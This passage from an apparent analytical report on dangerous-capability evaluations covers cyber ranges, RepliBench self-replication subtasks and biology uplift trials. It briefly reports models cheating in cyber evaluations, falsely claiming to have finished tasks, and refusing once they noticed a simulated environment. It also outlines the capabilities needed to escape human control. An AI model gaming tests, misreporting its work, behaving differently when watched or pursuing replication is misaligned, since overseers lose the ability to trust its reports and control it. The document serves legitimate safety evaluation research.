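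The same average can also come from very different models. On a ten-step task, a model that always stops after step six averages six steps and never finishes. A model that stops after step two in half of its runs and completes the rest also averages six steps, but it finishes half the time. Anterola and colleagues report that two models both averaged 22 steps on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. One completed two of ten runs and the other completed six, a difference small enough to be chance.

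Milestones also reflect a view of how the task should be done. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents on hacking exercises by counting the checkpoints they reach, which are taken from published solutions. This works because each exercise has a single solution path. On a task with several paths, an agent could reach the goal by a different one and get a low score.

*τ₀-VLA* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, uses a more flexible scheme that records which milestones depend on which others, so skipping one blocks credit only for those that depend on it. A robot gets half credit for a step it completes after a failed attempt, though the whole task can still count as a success. Half credit could mislead in a safety test, because a break-in can succeed even if it takes several attempts.

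*InteractiveWorld* (2026) scores the whole task and its component capabilities separately. A model can demonstrate some of these capabilities even when it fails the task, and completing the task doesn't show that it demonstrated all of them.

Testers can also help the model at a step it fails and let it continue. Otherwise, they may learn almost nothing about the later steps. If a model gets past step three only 10 percent of the time, at least nine in ten runs end before step four. If testers help it past step three, they might find that it completes nearly all the remaining steps. They need to know this if some users could do step three themselves.

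A run in which someone helps the model can overstate the model's ability, because the helper has corrected its mistakes. In the running-total experiment, models without extended reasoning were much more accurate on the hundredth turn when Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with correct ones. Testers should therefore report each intervention and what it supplied, and count the run as a failure when they estimate what the model can do alone. When they make a claim about what the model can do with a person, they have to ask whether the intended users could have given the same help.

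## What cyber and self-replication tests show about parts and wholes

Testers have published more results on computer intrusion, both the whole task and its parts, than on any other dangerous task. Many of these results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models. For self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, AISI has published tests of the parts but not of the whole, so any claim about the whole task is still a prediction.

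### Isolated exercises and a 32-step attack

The isolated exercises are mostly "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to read hidden text called a flag. Each task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels, from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience.

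Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, as reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

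AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with planted weaknesses, to measure something closer to a whole attack. In 2025, one of its ranges had nine flags, each requiring a sequence of actions. Models were getting better at the easiest of the first three flags but rarely got the second or third, even when AISI tested each flag separately. At that point, testing the parts and testing the whole gave similar results.

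A harder range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must take full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The following month, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

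By then the isolated exercises had become too easy to reveal much about these models. Six of them would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But six tasks are too few to justify expecting the same result on the 20-hour attack, even if it is treated as two 10-hour tasks in a row. Even if AISI had drawn the six at random from all long cyber tasks, a model that can't do 39 percent of such tasks could still complete all of them.

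### What the finishing rate implies about each step

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the product model would give the success rate per step as the 32nd root of the finishing rate:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963 and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

| Attempts that finished | Implied rate per step | 95% interval for the finishing rate | The same interval per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 7% to 65% | 91.9% to 98.7% |
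| 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 26% to 88% | 95.9% to 99.6% |

On these assumptions, the newer checkpoint needed to be only two percentage points better at each step to finish twice as often. A component test would need roughly 900 trials of each checkpoint to detect that difference reliably. The ten runs don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better either, since two equally capable models could easily finish 3 of 10 and 6 of 10.

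The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps and three of them finished, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step had a success rate of 96.3 percent, those seven would have stopped after about 12. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts, whereas a model with that average should finish about two if the steps were equally hard. So the later steps may well be harder, although ten runs per model are too few to be sure.

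A model on the range can try again after a failure, so the implied rates are also higher than a test with one attempt per step would measure. If Mythos Preview got four independent tries at each step, it would need to succeed on only 56 percent of tries to reach 96.3 percent per step. A tester who saw a 56 percent success rate in component tests and raised it to the 32nd power would predict about one finish in a hundred million attempts.

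All ten attempts were on the same network, so even a precise finishing rate would apply only to that network. AISI had a second range, Cooling Tower, focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. In May, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

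### Similar scores on the parts, different results on the whole

The most direct way to check whether parts predict the whole is to take models that score similarly on isolated exercises and compare them on a cyber range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 for two open-weight models. One of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 isolated tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the 32-step attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

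The drop was larger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but did worse on the 32-step attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was not among the strongest even when it came out. A developer who used the isolated scores to predict how far the two open-weight models would get through the attack would have overestimated both.

The difference in token limits seems unlikely to explain the different results. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the isolated tasks and 100 million on the range, and some models may make better use of the extra tokens. But when AISI repeated the isolated comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

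AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many isolated tasks. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also can't tell from the model's progress whether it lacks a hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. A harder isolated task might reveal the missing skill but probably wouldn't reveal the planning problem.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, also reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from errors they have caused. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, has since used these scenarios to compare two OpenAI models. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* include three kinds of isolated task:

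| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The newer model, Astra, gained at most 15 points on the isolated tasks but more than doubled its success on the scenarios. The product model, which multiplies the success rates of the steps, predicts that small gains near the top of the scale can have large effects on whole scenarios, but it gets the amount wrong. Eight steps at 85 percent each would give Sol's 27 percent. At Astra's 100 percent per step, the same calculation predicts success on every scenario, but Astra failed 41 percent of the time. A perfect score on a small set of exercises shows that the exercises have become too easy, but not how often the model would fail on harder steps.

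Astra succeeded more often on whole scenarios than on isolated evasion tasks, so either many of the scenarios need little evasion or the model can recover when an attempt at evasion fails. Someone who treated the evasion score as a limit on success in whole scenarios would have underestimated Astra.

Irregular worked with OpenAI on this evaluation, which had only 22 isolated tasks and ten scenarios, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. The gain on the scenarios is still large, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once.

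### What the simulated networks leave out

A range is itself a proxy for a real intrusion. AISI's ranges have no defenders who respond to the attack and little of the defensive software that companies often use. A model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

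RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders, not just isolated exercises and passive targets. RAND's researchers also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, so a model that stalls on the range might get further where another attacker has already made progress.

The ranges can also make a model look weaker than it would be in practice, because results depend on how much computing AISI allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted models' progress against tokens used for the 32-step attack and six other benchmarks. They found that larger token budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity, and that newer models reached higher scores when given a lot of computing. Mythos Preview was still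 improving on the 32-step attack when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices, so many attackers could afford a much larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model that fails at a fixed token budget may only have run out of tokens. They want evaluators to plot performance against compute instead of reporting a single score, and to compare old and new models at the same budgets. The same problem affects comparisons between parts and wholes. If a model passes every isolated exercise but fails the 32-step attack with ten million tokens, it may have trouble joining the steps, or it may have needed more tokens.

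In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have relied on shortcuts that wouldn't exist in a real network.

Irregular's third set of tests, FrontierCyber, is meant to be closer to real conditions. It uses current commercial and open-source software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular says the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

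Irregular had sorted these challenges by expected difficulty. Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones, so below the hardest category the labels hardly predicted its results. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, but it solved more of the hard ones (39 percent) than the medium ones (30 percent). This mismatch between expected difficulty and results is a problem for safety cases that start from the easiest routes to harm, as Goemans and colleagues' template does.

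Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method for scoring cyber scenarios, mentions a recent intrusion in which a swarm of autonomous agents kept up an attack for several days and crossed several security boundaries. One incident can't provide a success rate, but it shows that models can join the steps of an attack outside a simulation.

### Self-replication: testing the parts alone

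Self-replication is harder to test as a whole, because a realistic test would involve real companies, real money and a system that might be difficult to shut down. In an early attempt in 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.0 models simplified tasks related to self-replication and other dangerous capabilities. They divided the tasks into milestones to measure partial progress, and found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities.

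A more systematic attempt followed in 2025 with AISI's *RepliBench*. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They started from a system that has successfully replicated and asked what it must have been able to do. They arrived at four capabilities:

- obtaining a copy of its own weights (the learned parameters that make up the model);
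- obtaining money or computing power;
- getting the copy to run on the new computers;
- keeping access to those computers and avoiding being brought back under human control.

They divided these further into 20 evaluations, each with several tasks, and ran them in closed environments, simulating outside services where possible.

AISI tested seven models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had trouble setting up lasting copies of themselves and getting past realistic protections on model weights, and they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

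A chance of one half over ten attempts is a fairly lenient standard. If the attempts are independent, it corresponds to a success rate of 6.7 percent per attempt. A system that had to complete four such tasks in a row would succeed about 6 percent of the time with ten tries at each, but about twice in 100,000 with one try at each. The predicted success rate therefore changes by a factor of about 3,000 depending on whether the real task allows retries, which RepliBench can't be used to determine.

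AISI thinks that a model that can't do every one of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all can. The first inference depends on the fault tree including every route to replication, and it could miss a route around the identity check. AISI says a model that can't pass this check would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help. But the models could already use cryptocurrency and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, so a model might not need a bank account.

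Some failures also had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never begun, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically questionable. An evaluation with many such failures would understate what the model could do.

### What supports the judgment that replication was unlikely

By December 2025, AISI could report the trend on 11 of the 20 evaluations, which tested whether models could obtain weights, obtain computing power, copy themselves onto it and persist there. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent. AISI still judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

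It gave three reasons. A system would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled at the later ones. And the tasks were simplified versions of what a system would have to do in the real world. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself.

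The first two reasons are weaker than they look. Suppose a model succeeded 90 percent of the time at each of two early stages and 30 percent at each of two later ones, an average of 60 percent. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7 percent chance of completing every stage in a single attempt, but 50 independent attempts would have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. These numbers are invented, and failed attempts in the real world would alert people and make later ones harder. Still, we can't conclude from the component scores alone that the chance of replication is near zero.

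So the argument depends mostly on the third reason, the gap between simplified tasks and real ones. This reason is plausible, since real providers may notice odd behavior and real owners have reason to remove a program they didn't install. But AISI had no end-to-end results to compare with the component scores, so its support for this reason is a judgment about how the tests differ from reality. It describes realistic end-to-end tests as a direction for future research and a significant challenge.

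The judgment also applies to models from the summer of 2025. AISI's blog has not announced a new round of RepliBench results since then, and progress on cyber ranges is a reason not to assume the judgment still holds. In December 2025, AISI wrote that the best models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, it reported that Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack.

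### How well the parts predicted the whole

In the cyber tests, scores on isolated exercises were a fair guide to the direction of progress on whole attacks. Models that became much better at the exercises also got further through the attacks. No model finished the 32-step range until April 2026, so a safety team that tracked only finishes would have missed more than a year of evidence that the skills were improving.

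Scores on isolated exercises were a poor guide to how much the models could do in whole scenarios. They overestimated the two open-weight models and gave little sign of how much better Astra would be than Sol. They also became much less informative once the strongest models were passing nearly all the exercises, which is when a developer most needs to know what those models can do. Harder exercises would help, but a developer who wants to estimate the chance of a completed attack also needs results from whole attacks, on more than one or two networks and with someone defending them.

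For self-replication, nobody can yet say whether results on the parts overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to do the whole. The cyber results suggest treating the rise from 5 to 60 percent as a real warning, but they don't provide a way to convert 60 percent into a probability that a model could replicate. They also give little reason to expect that models will keep struggling with the later stages.

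## From written biology tests to laboratory work and harm

A language model can carry out a computer intrusion by itself, but growing a virus takes materials, equipment and somebody's hands. A model's knowledge of biology is dangerous mainly because a person might act on it. Anyone who goes from a high score on a written test to a warning about biological weapons therefore relies on four claims:

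1. The model correctly answers written questions about laboratory work.
2. It can find what is wrong with a procedure or an experiment.
3. It makes a person more successful at the bench.
4. It brings a particular person or group closer to causing harm.

Researchers have a lot of data on the first claim and some on the second. The third rests largely on one trial, and there is very little evidence on the fourth.

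### Answering questions about virology

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes its first open-weight model, says the VCT measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

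For a human baseline, SecureBio gave about three dozen virologists questions from their own sub-fields that they had not helped to write or review. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1 percent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on questions from their own specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that some older models also beat most of the experts, with GPT-4o ahead of 53 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of 67 percent.

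In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. The latest models score between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times.

A second version of the test, from July 2026, has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. On those 107, experts scored 21.1 percent. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts on these questions.

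The scoring rule makes this gap wider than it would be if each statement were scored separately. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 21 percent would correspond to judging about 80 percent of statements correctly, and GLM-5.2's 56 percent would correspond to about 92 percent.

Scores also depend on which questions a model refuses. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on a written test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4 percent of the questions and scored 78.3 percent, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and scored 63.3 percent. Someone who saw only the scores would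 think that Rosalind knew more.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide some of a model's knowledge. Rosalind scored 85 percent on this measure. The company says such tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

### Finding errors and choosing the next experiment

As Batalis pointed out, a model that finds errors inserted into a protocol may still be unable to help when an experiment fails. Inserted errors are always in the text, but an experiment can fail even when the written procedure is fine, because of a contaminated sample or a slip that the user never noticed and so can't report to the model.

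Batalis compares such tests to experiments on cells in a dish. A drug may kill cancer cells there but fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumor. Similarly, a model's advice can be correct but not help a user who doesn't ask for it, misunderstands it or can't carry it out.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) came closer to testing real troubleshooting. The researchers, from Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from the records of actual experiments in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent gets everything the laboratory knew at some point and has to decide what to do next. Graders then compare its answer with what the laboratory decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria.

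The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. This affects the later claims because an experienced biologist can supply the hint and a novice usually can't. The evidence is limited, since each agent attempted each task only once, and the laboratory's own decision may not have been the only good one.

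OpenAI thinks many benchmarks make interpretation too easy. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

### Uplift on paper

To measure how much a model helps people, Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

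U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny, but in a small study it can easily arise by chance. If ten people try a task without the model and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

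The ratio also leaves out the absolute size of the change. It is 4 whether success rises from 1 to 4 percent or from 20 to 80 percent.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift on eight sets of written and computer-based problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, each did longer coding tasks under one of the two conditions.

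Overall, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high for people with models, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, roughly three and a half times as high. On the VCT, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, above the 22.2 percent that experts had scored with 15 to 30 minutes per question.

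The novices' scores are not good evidence that they had become better virologists than the experts. The experts can presumably do many things in a laboratory that the test doesn't cover, and the novices could do little more than copy or check a model's answer. They often made it worse. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using models scored 25.3 percent.

In one task, a long virology design problem, the models gave no measurable help. People with models scored 53.4 percent, and people without them scored 58.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had been given the key scientific paper. If so, uplift depends on the other resources a person has as well as on the model.

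Tests of written plans have also shown large effects. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using only the internet. If 20 percent had succeeded with the internet alone, 54 percent would have succeeded with the model. Participants in that comparison did not have to get the protocol to work.

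### A trial at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet. The other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

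The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions for reaching it. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus) made up the core sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

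| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Among all participants, no single task showed a statistically significant difference, though success rates were higher with models on four of the five. The difference on the cell task was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

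Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that people with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of any benefit. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, they estimated a ratio of only 1.32, whereas multiplying 1.42 across the tasks would nearly triple the completion rate.

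Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. That group finished the cell task about six days sooner. More of its members got started and got further, but they were no more likely to reach the end within eight weeks.

### How much nine completions can settle

People have cited this trial as evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger, and it does give a reason to doubt that a large gain on a written test means a similar gain in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and in some cases Claude Opus 4, so older models can't explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. But the two studies used different tasks and people, and nobody has given the same novices both kinds of test.

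The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead.

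For a result like this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would worry them, then check whether the data rule it out. Their example of a worrying effect is a ratio of 5. Both the trial's intervals stop well short of that, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a fivefold effect for these novices with these models. It can't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

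Other features of the trial also limit what we can infer from it about real misuse. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants were given a working laboratory and did not have to acquire most of their materials, set up equipment or join the tasks into one project. But a determined person could study in the evenings, ask other people for help and keep going for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case with frontier models.

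The participants were described as novices, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half were from biological science fields. A trial with people who had never studied biology, or with trained technicians, might give a different result.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Two different explanations could account for the low completion rate. One is that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Some evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to learn a movement by watching it. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at the cell task.

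The other explanation is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A virologist might notice the errors, but Hong and colleagues think that novices often couldn't, and that expert-written test questions hide this problem because they already contain the right terms and relevant details. The quality of the advice also depended on how well the participants prompted the models.

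The next generation of models may give much more uplift if the obstacle is bad advice, but more accurate text won't remove the obstacle if it is a lack of manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose suitable materials on a computer before doing any physical work. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones.

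| Stage, for the group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

So only 29 people, rather than 56, had a real chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. At that rate, about 25 would have succeeded if all 60 had chosen correctly. That figure is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. Estimating uplift would also require the same calculation for the group without models.

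Still, the reanalysis suggests that some of the failures came from the models' bad advice rather than from poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models did much worse when prompts were poor. They think future trials could find more uplift. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models yet, so this remains a prediction.

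### Developers' own trials

AI companies have also run uplift trials. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial on acquiring biological weapons. The trial measured only planning, not actual acquisition. It therefore covers a part of the path to harm that Hong and colleagues left out, but not the laboratory work they tested.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which was one reason the company placed Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A planning trial is faster than an eight-week laboratory study and can be finished before a release. It also covers several hours or days of work with a model, which a set of test questions doesn't.

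The main weakness of such studies is their small size. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only 8 to 10 participants. If two of ten people succeeded without a model and five of ten with it, the success rate would be 2.5 times as high with the model, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about one time in six. Scores on a scale contain more information than a count of successes, so a developer can learn something from small groups. But graders then have to judge how good a plan is, and nobody can check their judgment by carrying out the plan.

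Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize published developer studies for lacking control groups and using inconsistent methods. Companies use different tasks and criteria, so a ratio of 2 from one and 3 from another doesn't show which model gives more help. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

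### The actor's distance to harm

Even a precise estimate of uplift for novices would not determine how dangerous a model is, because people start with different skills and resources. CSIS describes this with gates and ladders. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is whatever that actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, staff, equipment and materials. A model can add to the ladder by explaining a method, such as uranium enrichment, or by diagnosing a failure, but it cannot supply equipment such as centrifuges.

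The ladder is a useful picture, but it makes progress look steadier than it may be, because every added rung brings the climber closer. If the knowledge and the practical work are both necessary, the chance of overall success is the chance of getting the knowledge right multiplied by the chance of then succeeding at everything else. Better knowledge therefore does little for someone who can't do the rest. Some invented numbers illustrate this for three actors, each of whom needs to succeed at both parts. The model improves only the knowledge.

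| Actor | Knowledge, without and with the model | Everything else | Success, without and with | Uplift ratio | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% → 20% | 2% | 0.1% → 0.4% | 4.0 | 0.3 points |
| Trained biologist | 50% → 80% | 40% | 20% → 32% | 1.6 | 12 points |
| State program | 95% → 97% | 90% | 85.5% → 87.3% | 1.02 | 1.8 points |

The model raises the novice's chance of success by the largest ratio, but it adds the most to the biologist's chance, because the biologist already has much of what the model can't supply. The total risk also depends on how many people would try. With the model's help, a thousand novices would produce three more successes, and ten biologists would produce about one more. A safety team would miss part of this risk if it measured only novice uplift, or if it dismissed novices because they nearly always fail.

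Some evidence suggests that skilled people with good equipment can get substantial help from these models. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on a harmless protein. GPT-5 worked out the details of more than 36,000 experiments, and a robotic laboratory ran them. The team made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier result. Hong's novices also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks of their trial.

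This was not an uplift study, because it had no comparison group working without the model. The scientists also chose the problem and set the limits, and the largest improvement came when they gave GPT-5 new tools and improved their own materials at the same time. The result does fit the idea that a model is more useful to people who can judge its suggestions and act on them. CSIS makes a similar point about researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested nearly 300 designs and found 16 that worked, but they needed specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a lot of expert laboratory work.

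CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each do with and without a model. The public trials described here cover only novices. Experts would be harder to study, partly because they already succeed at many tasks that are safe to test, which leaves less room for improvement. The uplift ratio would stay close to 1 for a state program that would probably succeed without the model, however good the model was, so testers would have to measure whether the model made the work faster, larger in scale or easier to hide.

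## What a failed test does and does not show

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial left open whether the models gave novices little help or whether the trial was too small to detect their help. Any failed test of a dangerous capability raises a similar doubt. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused to continue, or needed a tool that nobody gave it. A success is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a test network without cheating can break into that network under those conditions.

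In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a success on a test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and argue that failures cannot establish an upper bound. Developers still cite failures when they decide that a model is safe to release. A model's failure to show a capability on a limited set of tasks can be good evidence that it lacks the capability only if the test would probably have revealed the capability in a model that had it.

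### How far a negative should lower the estimate

Suppose the developer of the laboratory model thinks, before any testing, that there is a 30 percent chance it can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Models without this capability pass the test 5 percent of the time anyway, perhaps because they have memorized some answers. Call the test's detection rate d, the chance that a model with the capability passes. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it has the capability after all:

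P(capable | failed) = 0.30(1 − d) / (0.30(1 − d) + 0.70 × 0.95)

If 300 of 1,000 such models have the capability, a test with a detection rate of 60 percent misses 120 of them, and 665 of the other 700 also fail. So 120 of the 785 models that fail, or 15 percent, are capable. If the detection rate is 95 percent, only 15 of the 680 that fail, or 2 percent, are capable.

| Detection rate | Chance the model is capable if it fails | Chance the model is capable if it passes |
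|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 63% |
| 60% | 15% | 84% |
| 95% | 2% | 89% |

Raising the detection rate from 60 to 95 percent hardly changes what the developer should conclude from a pass, but it makes a failure about seven times as reassuring. If the detection rate is only 20 percent, a failure should barely change the developer's mind.

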